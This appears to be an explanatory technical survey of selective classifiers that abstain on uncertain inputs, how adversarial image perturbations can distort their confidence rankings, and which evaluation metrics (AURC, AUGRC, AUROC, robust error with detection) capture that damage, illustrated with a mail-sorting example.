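# Selective classification under adversarial attack: does abstaining on uncertain inputs still work?

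## How a classifier abstains, and what an attacker can change

A selective classifier is a machine-learning model that either assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scanned form, to a class or abstains (also called "rejecting" the input). Rejected inputs usually go to a person or to a slower, better model. The choice depends on a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be right. This works well on ordinary data, but it is less clear that it works when someone has tampered with the inputs, because a small, deliberate change to an image can alter both the answer and the confidence score.

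*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) mentions mail sorting as an example. A machine reads the zip code on each envelope, and a clerk reads it when the machine's reading is uncertain. Suppose that 1,000 letters arrive and that the machine would misread 50 of them if it read them all. The 100 letters with the lowest-confidence readings go to the clerk, and these include 41 of the 50 misreadings. The machine then sorts the other 900 letters and gets 9 wrong.

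### Predictor, score and threshold

Formally, a predictor f maps an input x to a class, a score κ(x) measures confidence in that prediction, and a threshold θ turns the score into a decision g(x):

g(x) = 1 (answer) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 (abstain) otherwise

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

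Here E is the average over inputs x and their true classes y, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the sorting office example, coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%, and selective risk is 9/900, or 1%. A machine that reads everything has an error rate of 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. Some papers use an uncertainty score instead and answer when it falls below the threshold, which only reverses the order.

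Chow (1957) studied character recognition on documents such as cheques, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the optimal rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. Under this rule, the classifier names the most probable class if its probability, given the input, reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. To derive the threshold, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and rejecting has a loss of c, so the classifier should answer when p ≥ 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it should answer only when p is at least 0.9.

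Chow's rule requires the true probabilities and may not be optimal when applied to estimates of them. Later researchers therefore studied what a learner can achieve from data alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification", defined the classifier as the pair (f, g), and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. One strategy they analysed keeps every hypothesis that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. The adversary in their framework chooses the data distribution before training but does not alter test inputs afterwards.

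Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took a trained network and used a labelled sample to pick a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 1% target gave about 79% coverage and a measured selective risk of 0.92%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, they could guarantee a 2% error with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, so it no longer holds if an attacker alters the inputs after the operator has fixed the threshold.

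The confidence score only has to rank inputs usefully, with likely errors at the bottom. Doubling every score and the threshold would not change which inputs the classifier abstains on. So a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still work for deciding when to abstain. To defeat it, an attacker has to change the ranking or push inputs across the threshold.

### Where the confidence score comes from

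*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that condenses them into one number. The distinction matters because two papers that both use "dropout uncertainty" may compute different quantities.

The simplest score needs only an ordinary network. Its last layer outputs one number z_k for each class k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

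p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest p_k is the confidence score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, and that a digit classifier gave random noise 91%. These scores are therefore misleading as probabilities of being correct. They are still useful for abstention, which needs correct answers to score higher than errors, because a random correct answer on CIFAR-10 outscored a random error 93% of the time.

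Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities can serve as an uncertainty score because it is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. The three-class predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 (with natural logarithms).

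Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at test time, run the same input through the network repeatedly, and take the mean and variance of the outputs. Papers derive different scores from these outputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used the variance of the output for the most probable class, negated to make it a confidence score. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, while *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) takes the highest averaged probability.

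A deep ensemble instead trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks by default, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the same training data. If the networks disagree about an unusual input, the average spreads over several classes and the highest averaged probability falls. Training and running five networks takes five times the computation of one.

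All of these scores come from networks whose training ignored abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained the selector together with the classifier. A shared network feeds three output heads. The prediction head names the class and the selection head outputs a number between 0 and 1. An auxiliary head has to classify every training example, because without it the shared layers would learn too early from only the part of the data that the selector favours. The loss for the prediction and selection heads is

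selective loss on the training data + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²

where c is the target coverage and λ, 32 in their experiments, sets the penalty for falling short of it. By default the network answers when the selection head exceeds 0.5. Coverage drifts on new data, though: with a target of 75%, the CIFAR-10 network answered about 80% of test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by moving the cut-off to the value that rejects a share 1 − c of an unlabelled validation set. One pass per image is enough, where their dropout baseline took 100.

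Evidential networks change the output itself. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class, which they call evidence. The values α_k = e_k + 1 are then the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With K classes and S = Σ_k α_k,

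expected probability of class k = α_k / S

uncertainty u = K / S

In their worked example there are ten classes, with 40 units of evidence for the first and none for the others. This gives S = 50 and u = 0.2, and the first class has an expected probability of 41/50, or 0.82. If the 40 units are instead split evenly between two classes, u stays at 0.2, even though the two classes tie at 0.42 and the classifier has no basis for choosing between them. The entropy of the expected probabilities, however, rises from 0.87 to 1.35. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses this entropy as the uncertainty score for its evidential classifier.

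### What an attacker can do to an input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has computed in order to make the model fail. To say what "small" means, researchers choose a distance and a perturbation budget ε, and allow the attacker any input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value can change by at most ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the two images, so a large change in a few pixels can count as much as a tiny change in all of them. The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change.

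A threat model specifies the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only query it, and in Galil and El-Yaniv's version the replies contain only predicted labels, not scores. Such an attacker can still compute perturbations on other networks for the same task and rely on them to work on the target too.

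White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, which shows for each pixel which direction of change raises the model's loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size a. As Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, each step is

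x_(t+1) = Proj(x_t + a · sign(∇ loss(f(x_t), y)))

where Proj brings the image back within the budget whenever a step has left it. The usual loss is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. Nothing obliges the attacker to use that loss, however. With the confidence score in its place, the same procedure attacks the decision to abstain.

Badly chosen PGD settings will make a weak model look strong. Gradient masking will do the same, because the gradients give the attack no useful direction even though a small change to the input would cause an error. AutoAttack is a standard response to both problems. It combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the model, and it has no parameters for the tester to tune. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

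Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, PGD searches for the perturbations δ that raise the loss most, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples:

minimise over the weights: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

This is the main practical defence against wrong answers. Its objective concerns class labels and, as Sournac and colleagues point out, does not explicitly require the remaining errors to rank as more uncertain than correct answers. A network could therefore resist more attacks and still assign high confidence to the errors that get through.

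### Three goals

Suppose someone who prints envelopes in bulk can add specks around the zip code that are too faint for a person to notice. This attacker might have any of three goals.

The first is an accepted error, a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the abstention rule. The specks make the classifier read a 1 as a 7, but its score stays high, so the letter goes to the wrong town without the clerk seeing it.

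Alternatively, the attacker can leave every reading unchanged and disrupt the order of the confidence scores. Specks on misread envelopes raise their scores and specks on correctly read ones lower them, so the clerk receives letters the machine read correctly while the misread ones go out. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that this label-preserving attack needs smaller changes, because no input has to cross into another class, and that it can partly succeed, since ranking even one error above one correct answer does some harm. An operator who monitors only the machine's overall accuracy will see no change. The attacker needs to know which readings are wrong to push each score the right way, though a second accurate model may be a good enough guide.

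The third possibility is mass abstention. The specks lower the machine's confidence on nearly every envelope, so it sends almost the whole delivery to the clerk and becomes practically useless.

The table continues the invented figures from the start. In the second row, the attacker produces 20 new accepted errors. In the third, the attacker swaps the 41 misread letters in the clerk's pile for 41 correctly read ones. In the last, the attacker leaves the machine only ten letters.

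| | Letters the machine sorts | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Misreadings among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 9 | 90% | 1.0% | 50 |
| Accepted errors | 900 | 29 | 90% | 3.2% | 70 |
| Spoiled ranking | 900 | 50 | 90% | 5.6% | 50 |
| Mass abstention | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0% | 50 |

If an attack disrupts the ranking of confidence scores, selective risk, the error rate on the inputs the classifier accepts, rises above the 5% error rate it would have if it never abstained. Abstaining then makes the accepted predictions less accurate. If the attack instead causes mass abstention, selective risk falls to zero, which looks like an improvement when reported alone. An operator can restore coverage by lowering the threshold if the attack lowered all scores by a similar amount, but changing the threshold can't correct a disrupted ranking.

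Ledda and colleagues classify these attacks by whether they lower or raise the uncertainty score, U. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises γ · U(x + δ). Setting γ = 1 gives an over-confidence attack, which lowers uncertainty, and γ = −1 gives an under-confidence attack, which raises it. They describe the first as a threat to a system's integrity and the second as a threat to its availability, since it could, for example, make a doctor recheck tumour images unnecessarily. An attacker can use over-confidence attacks to get wrong answers accepted, under-confidence attacks on all inputs to cause mass abstention, and both to spoil the ranking. Ledda and colleagues implemented only the over-confidence attack, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that the under-confidence case had remained theoretical.

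A model's own operator can also cause mass abstention. Rabanser studies an operator who deliberately makes a model uncertain about chosen groups of people, to deny them service while appearing cautious. Because this attack changes the model and not the inputs, defences against perturbed inputs do not address it.

### Why the attack has to take the abstention rule into account

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole system, including the confidence score and the rule that uses it. A test of a selective classifier needs one because an attack that aims only for a wrong label may produce inputs on which the classifier abstains, so the error is never accepted.

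In a two-class network, softmax confidence depends only on the size of the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. A margin of 3 gives 95% confidence and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. If the classifier answers only at 90% confidence or above and an image starts with a margin of 3, an attacker can force abstention by lowering the margin by a little over 0.8. Lowering it by just over 3 produces the wrong label, but with confidence barely above 50%, so the classifier abstains. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must lower the margin by about 5.2, to −2.2. In this simple case, abstention makes it considerably harder to cause an accepted error, but it also gives the attacker a much easier way to cause trouble, which is to force the classifier to abstain.

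If a tester's attack stops as soon as the label is wrong, the resulting inputs lie just past the boundary between the classes, where confidence is lowest, and the rule rejects nearly all of them. The tester concludes that abstention catches adversarial inputs, but never tried for the fall of 5.2 that the budget may well have allowed. Ledda and colleagues describe the same pattern for scores based on the variance of repeated predictions. Variance rises while the label flips, then drops once the wrong class scores well above the others.

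Running the attack for longer does not always produce a wrong prediction confident enough to be accepted. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the true class, which does not determine the confidence of a wrong prediction when there are more than two classes. For example, with the true class listed first, the predictions (0.02, 0.50, 0.48) and (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) have the same loss, but a 90% confidence threshold rejects the first and accepts the second. Maximizing this loss with PGD therefore does not favor the second. Standard AutoAttack has a similar limitation because it counts any wrong label as a success, regardless of confidence.

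An adaptive attacker changes the objective to suit the goal. To cause an accepted error, the attacker can choose a wrong class and raise its probability until it clears the threshold. Against Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, the attacker computes the gradient through the average of many predictions, since fooling one random pass or one member may hardly move the average. SelectiveNet has a separate selection head, so the attacker has to make that head accept the input as well as change the predicted class. To cause mass abstention, the attacker drops the wrong label from the objective and just lowers the score. Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on the damage, since a better search within the same budget might have found more.

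## Measuring risk, coverage and ranking under attack

How much harm an attack appears to do depends on the measure. For example, a classifier might answer eight of ten inputs correctly and give its two errors the lowest confidence scores. A label-preserving attack could then give those two errors the highest scores while accuracy stays at 80%.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

To draw the curve, the tester accepts the most confident input, then the two most confident, and so on up to all ten, and calculates the selective risk at each step.

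| Inputs accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, no attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Selective risk, attack | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |

At 80% coverage, the attack raises selective risk from 0 to 25%. The risk-coverage curves with and without the attack meet at full coverage, where the classifier answers every input, so the ranking makes no difference. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's selective risk was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage.

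They also proposed the area under the curve, AURC, as a one-number summary. On a finite test set it is the mean of the selective risks:

AURC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident inputs) / k

In the example, AURC is about 0.03 before the attack and 0.49 after it.

Even a perfect ranking leaves some area, because at high coverage the classifier has to accept its errors. With an error rate r, the smallest possible area is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.02 for r = 0.2, while the ten-point sum gives 0.03. Geifman and colleagues subtract the minimum to compare scores across problems, and call the remainder excess AURC, or E-AURC. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that the subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. In the example, E-AURC after the attack is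 0.45. If only one of the ten answers were wrong and the attack ranked it first, the ranking would be just as completely reversed, but E-AURC would be 0.28.

Tied scores can distort the computed area too. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an implementation that treats tied inputs as separate steps, which adds noise, especially where many inputs have a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. An attack that maximises confidence can produce such a cluster. If all ten inputs scored 1.00, the AURC could range from 0.03 to 0.49 depending on their order in the file. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) averages over random orderings of the tied inputs, which would give 0.20.

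### Ranking without accuracy

Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random error, with ties counting half. Random scores would give about 0.5. The example has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of one correct answer and one error. The correct answer gets higher confidence in all 16 pairs before the attack, and the error does in all 16 after it, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

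Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy varied widely, and they favour AUROC because it is largely unaffected by those differences. The same property makes AUROC risky to report alone under attack. Suppose another attack makes three more of the ten answers wrong and leaves all five errors at the bottom of the ranking. AUROC stays at 1, although half the answers are now wrong. If the attack makes every answer wrong, AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare with the errors.

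When two models have equal accuracy, AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) and the risk-coverage curve are less likely to disagree about which is better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for such models, one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's at every point if and only if its risk-coverage curve is too. A label-preserving attack doesn't change accuracy, so it meets this condition. If the two models' curves cross, AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve can still rank them differently.

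### The weight on confident errors

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC does not always improve when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, and that it is hard to interpret as a measure of ranking. They want a measure that avoids both problems, averages over thresholds to reflect both accuracy and ranking, and works with any confidence score and any definition of error.

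Both faults come from how AURC weights errors. An error at rank t is among the accepted inputs at every step from t to N, and at step k it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total contribution is therefore

(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

In the example, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010. The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites AURC for an infinite population as a weighted average of the losses, and proves that estimates from finite samples converge to it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight as −ln(q), where q is the share of inputs with higher confidence. An error halfway down the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one 0.1% of the way down has 6.9.

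Moving the errors around in the ten-input example shows the consequences. The last column is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 (no attack) | 80% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2 (attack) | 80% | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

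Suppose a classifier's ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident. AURC is about twice as high with errors at ranks 1 and 10 as with errors at ranks 5 and 6, though accuracy and AUROC are the same. Errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 give lower accuracy and AUROC than errors at ranks 1 and 10, but a better (lower) AURC.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout with predictive entropy, but the dropout score had the better AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones accounted for much of its AURC. Many of the confidently misclassified images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test set. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to their own measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

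The heavy weight on confident errors makes some sense under attack, since those are the errors an attacker wants. An operator who answers only the most confident tenth of inputs would care far more about an error at rank 1 than about one at rank 6. But that operator can report the selective risk at 10% coverage, which describes their one threshold more directly than an average over all thresholds.

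### AUGRC and what it separates

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. It equals coverage times selective risk. AUGRC is its average over thresholds:

AUGRC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident inputs) / N

An error at rank t now contributes (N − t + 1)/N², so the weight falls in equal steps from the first rank to the last. (The formula in their appendix has a minus sign before the final 1, which does not match the sum.) In the example, the errors contribute 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 before the attack and 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 after it.

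Counting pairs shows how AUGRC depends on accuracy and ranking. The number N − t + 1 is how many inputs the score places at or below the error, including the error itself. Suppose there are n_c correct answers and n_e errors. Adding up N − t + 1 over all the errors counts

- every pair in which an error outranks a correct answer: (1 − AUROC) · n_c · n_e
- every pair of errors: n_e(n_e − 1)/2
- every error once by itself: n_e

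Dividing the total by N², with acc = n_c/N, gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)² + (1 − acc)/(2N)

The last term disappears as the test set grows. What remains is the identity that Traub and colleagues derive by integrating over thresholds:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

In the example, the identity gives 0.02 before the attack and 0.18 after it. Each ten-point sum is higher by 0.2/20 = 0.01, and with 10,000 inputs the difference would be 0.00001.

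The term ½(1 − acc)² is what a perfect ranking would still leave, and it depends only on accuracy. The other term is the price of ranking badly. A label-preserving attack can change only that price, and at 80% accuracy it can add at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which the attack in the example does in full. AUGRC is also half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both errors or an error that outranks a correct answer. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half".)

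Because the identity multiplies the ranking term by acc · (1 − acc), a poor ranking matters more as accuracy falls towards 50%. The factor is 0.0475 for a model that is 95% accurate on clean images and 0.25 if an attack cuts its accuracy to 50%. The same fall in AUROC then has about five times the effect.

A defence can therefore raise accuracy under attack and still make abstention work less well. In an invented example, one model has 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 under attack, which gives an AUGRC of 0.175. A second model has 55% accuracy under attack but an AUROC of 0.60, which gives a worse AUGRC of 0.200. Using AUGRC, Sournac and colleagues report this pattern for several adversarial training methods.

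### Coverage at a fixed risk

Many operators set an error limit and want to know how many inputs they can answer within it. In the example, a 5% limit allows 80% coverage before the attack and none after it, because selective risk under attack never falls below 20%. A 20% limit allows 100% coverage both before and after, so the measure shows no damage. Because the measure uses only one point on the risk-coverage curve, whether it reveals an attack depends on the limit chosen.

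Metrics that average over thresholds can rank a model that never meets a required error limit above one that does. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on its confident predictions never loses. Model A still scores better on both AURC (0.05 against about 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18), where lower is better. With a 1% error limit, Model B can answer 40% of the time, while Model A can never answer. The problem also occurs in real networks. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC on ImageNet than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but only the transformer could exceed 95% accuracy,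 which it could do at any coverage below 50%.

An operator also has to estimate the risk from a limited number of labelled inputs. In the example, the classifier accepts eight inputs before the attack and gets all eight right, but the true error rate could still be as high as 31% at a 95% confidence level. Gogulapati therefore distinguishes the target risk, the upper bound computed from a labelled calibration set, and the error rate observed on test images. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, a classifier with a threshold on entropy accepted 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The observed rate is well below the target because the bound is conservative. With only 250 calibration images, no threshold on a score based on distances between the network's internal features could meet the target. Gogulapati records the risk as undefined in this case because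 there are no accepted inputs from which to calculate an error rate.

These bounds, like the guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), do not apply to attacked inputs, so an operator cannot assume that coverage measured on clean data will hold under attack.

### The distance from an ideal classifier

Another way to read the curve is to compare it, coverage by coverage, with the best that any ranking of the same answers could achieve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference the selective classification gap. If the classifier has accuracy a when it answers everything, an ideal ranking gives the following accuracy at coverage c:

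1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The gap is this value minus the actual accuracy. After the attack on the ten inputs, the gap is 100 percentage points at 20% coverage, 40 at 50%, 25 at 80% and 0 at full coverage. E-AURC is the average of the gap over all coverages, so the gap also shows at which coverages the attack does its damage.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- noise in the labels, which no classifier could predict
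- the limits of the model, which may be too simple for the task
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- statistical noise from a finite test set
- a remainder for imperfect training and for data that differ from the training data

The terms give an upper limit on the gap, but they are not exact shares of it. In the ten-input example, which has no ambiguous labels, ranking error accounts for the whole 25-point gap at 80% coverage. A tester can measure ranking error on the attacked inputs, but one who has only the clean data would have to count the damage in the remainder, along with other changes in the data.

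The decomposition also shows that recalibrating the scores with a function that preserves their order does not change ranking error. To reduce it, the defender needs a score that orders the inputs differently.

### When the threshold stays where it was

AUROC and all the areas so far depend only on the order of the inputs. A curve drawn from the attacked scores therefore assumes that the operator chooses a new threshold for each level of coverage after seeing those scores. A deployed system usually has one threshold, set on clean data.

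Suppose the eight correct answers in the example have confidence scores between 0.92 and 0.99, the two errors have scores of 0.70 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.90. An attacker can rank the errors above the correct answers by raising the errors' scores, lowering the correct answers' scores, or doing both. Suppose also that two correct answers still score above 0.90 when the attacker does both. The table compares these three attacks with one that lowers every score by 0.30.

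| Attack | AURC, curve redrawn | Risk at 80% coverage, threshold reset | Coverage at threshold 0.90 | Selective risk at threshold 0.90 | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| Raise errors, lower correct answers | 0.49 | 25% | 40% | 50% | 2 |
| Raise errors only | 0.49 | 25% | 100% | 20% | 2 |
| Lower correct answers only | 0.49 | 25% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
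| Lower every score by 0.30 | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The three attacks that reverse the ranking have identical redrawn curves, but the deployed system may answer everything, less than half or nothing, depending on the attack. The uniform fall leaves the redrawn curve perfect but stops the system from answering at all. Selective risk at the fixed threshold can also mislead. It is 50% under one attack and 20% under another, though the system accepts the same two errors under both. The risk is lower under the second attack because the system still gives more correct answers, so a tester should report coverage and risk together.

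Redrawn curves suit some operators, such as those who always set aside a fixed share of inputs. If a clerk takes the least confident tenth of each day's letters, the threshold moves with the scores. Galil and El-Yaniv draw their curves this way, matching the threshold to each coverage, and Sournac and colleagues define their training goal as low selective risk at a chosen coverage of attacked inputs. But an operator who receives a mix of clean and attacked inputs cannot set a separate threshold for the attacked ones without knowing which they are.

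Coverage can change even without an attacker. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms on clean images. Random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel left the false-alarm rate slightly below 5%. Noise of 32/255 raised it to 17.51%, counting only images on which the classifier's answer had not changed.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) fix the threshold before attacking, choosing it so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They do not report the AUROC for telling clean images from adversarial ones, because it includes thresholds that would reject an unacceptable share of clean images. That AUROC also differs from error-detection AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

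### The worst perturbation for each input

In the examples above, each input has one perturbed version. A worst-case measure counts an input as a failure if any perturbation within the budget ε succeeds.

Standard robust error requires the correct answer everywhere within the budget, so abstaining counts as an error. That gives a classifier no credit for refusing to answer a suspicious input. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore defines robust risk with detection, or robust error with detection. An input (x, y) counts as an error if

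- f(x) ≠ y, where abstaining on the original input also counts as wrong, or
- some x′ within distance ε receives an answer that is neither y nor an abstention.

The condition on the original input prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything.

Stutz and colleagues instead use a ratio at the fixed threshold. The denominator is the number of inputs with at least one allowed version that passes the threshold, and the numerator is the number with at least one allowed version that passes and is misclassified. The allowed versions include the unperturbed image, so an attacker who forces abstention on an image that originally passed does not remove it from the denominator. Such an attacker does not raise the error in either measure.

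As a result, the attack on the ten inputs does not change robust error with detection. Before the attack, at a threshold of 0.90, the classifier rejects the two inputs it would get wrong, and the measure counts both as errors, giving 20%. The attack makes the classifier accept those two wrong answers and reject some correct ones. The measure had already counted the two wrong answers as errors, and it does not count rejections caused by the attack as errors, so the result is still 20%. AURC rises from 0.03 to 0.49.

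### What abstaining should cost

Leaving rejections of perturbed inputs unpenalised also creates a bad incentive, because a designer can lower robust error with detection by building a system that answers unaltered test images and abstains at the slightest change. Such a system is useless wherever inputs carry ordinary noise, and an attacker can easily stop it from answering. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found nearly this behaviour in the method of Stutz and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The system rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, made it abstain.

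Their remedy is to demand correct answers close to the original input and to permit abstention farther away. For a number α between 0 and 1, an input counts as an error if

- some perturbation of size at most αε leads to a wrong answer or an abstention, or
- some perturbation of size at most ε leads to an accepted error.

Let R(α) be the share of inputs that count as errors. R(0) is robust error with detection, and R(1) is standard robust error. Chen and colleagues plot 1 − R(α) against α and call the result the robustness curve. A steep drop near α = 0 means the system abstains on inputs that have been changed only slightly.

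To reduce the curve to one number, they charge for each abstention according to the size r of the perturbation that caused it. An accepted error always costs 1. A step cost charges 1 for an abstention when r ≤ α₀ε and nothing beyond that point. A ramp cost falls gradually:

cost of abstaining = (1 − r/ε)^t

The total robust loss is the average, over inputs, of the largest cost an attacker can cause with a single perturbation. With a step cost, it is simply R(α₀). With a ramp cost, it is a weighted average of the whole curve:

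total robust loss = ∫₀¹ R(α) · t(1 − α)^(t−1) dα

A designer can therefore measure the curve once and compute the loss for any ramp later.

Two hypothetical classifiers show the effect of the penalty. Each answers eight of ten clean inputs correctly and abstains on the other two. An attacker can't make the first classifier answer any of the eight incorrectly, but can make it abstain on any of them with a perturbation of 1% of the budget. The second classifier answers two of the eight incorrectly under attack. On the other six, an attacker can only make it abstain, and needs at least half the budget to do so.

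| Measure | Hair-trigger classifier | Steady classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error with detection, R(0) | 20% | 40% |
| R(0.05), also the loss with a step cost at α₀ = 0.05 | 100% | 40% |
| Total robust loss, ramp with t = 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Standard robust error, R(1) | 100% | 100% |

When abstaining carries no penalty, the classifier that abstains after even small input changes looks twice as good as the other. Penalizing abstention on small changes reverses the ranking, and standard robust error does not distinguish the two classifiers.

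Chen and colleagues justify the falling cost by arguing that a classifier should be able to handle small changes, while abstaining may be the best available response to large ones. This is a sensible way to judge a classifier, but it may not match an operator's expenses, because a clerk takes as long to read a heavily altered envelope as a lightly altered one. Their definition of total loss also allows a constant cost for every abstention, like the c in Chow's rule, but the formula linking the loss to the curve does not cover that case, because it requires the cost to fall from 1 to 0 across the budget.

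Some errors are also more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while one makes more serious errors. Any measure that depends only on which of the ranked answers are wrong has the same limitation, including AUGRC with errors counted as 0 or 1. An operator who knows the loss from each error can use it in place of the 0 or 1 in selective risk or generalized risk.

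### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score still rank errors below correct answers? | Error-detection AUROC | Accuracy under the same attack |
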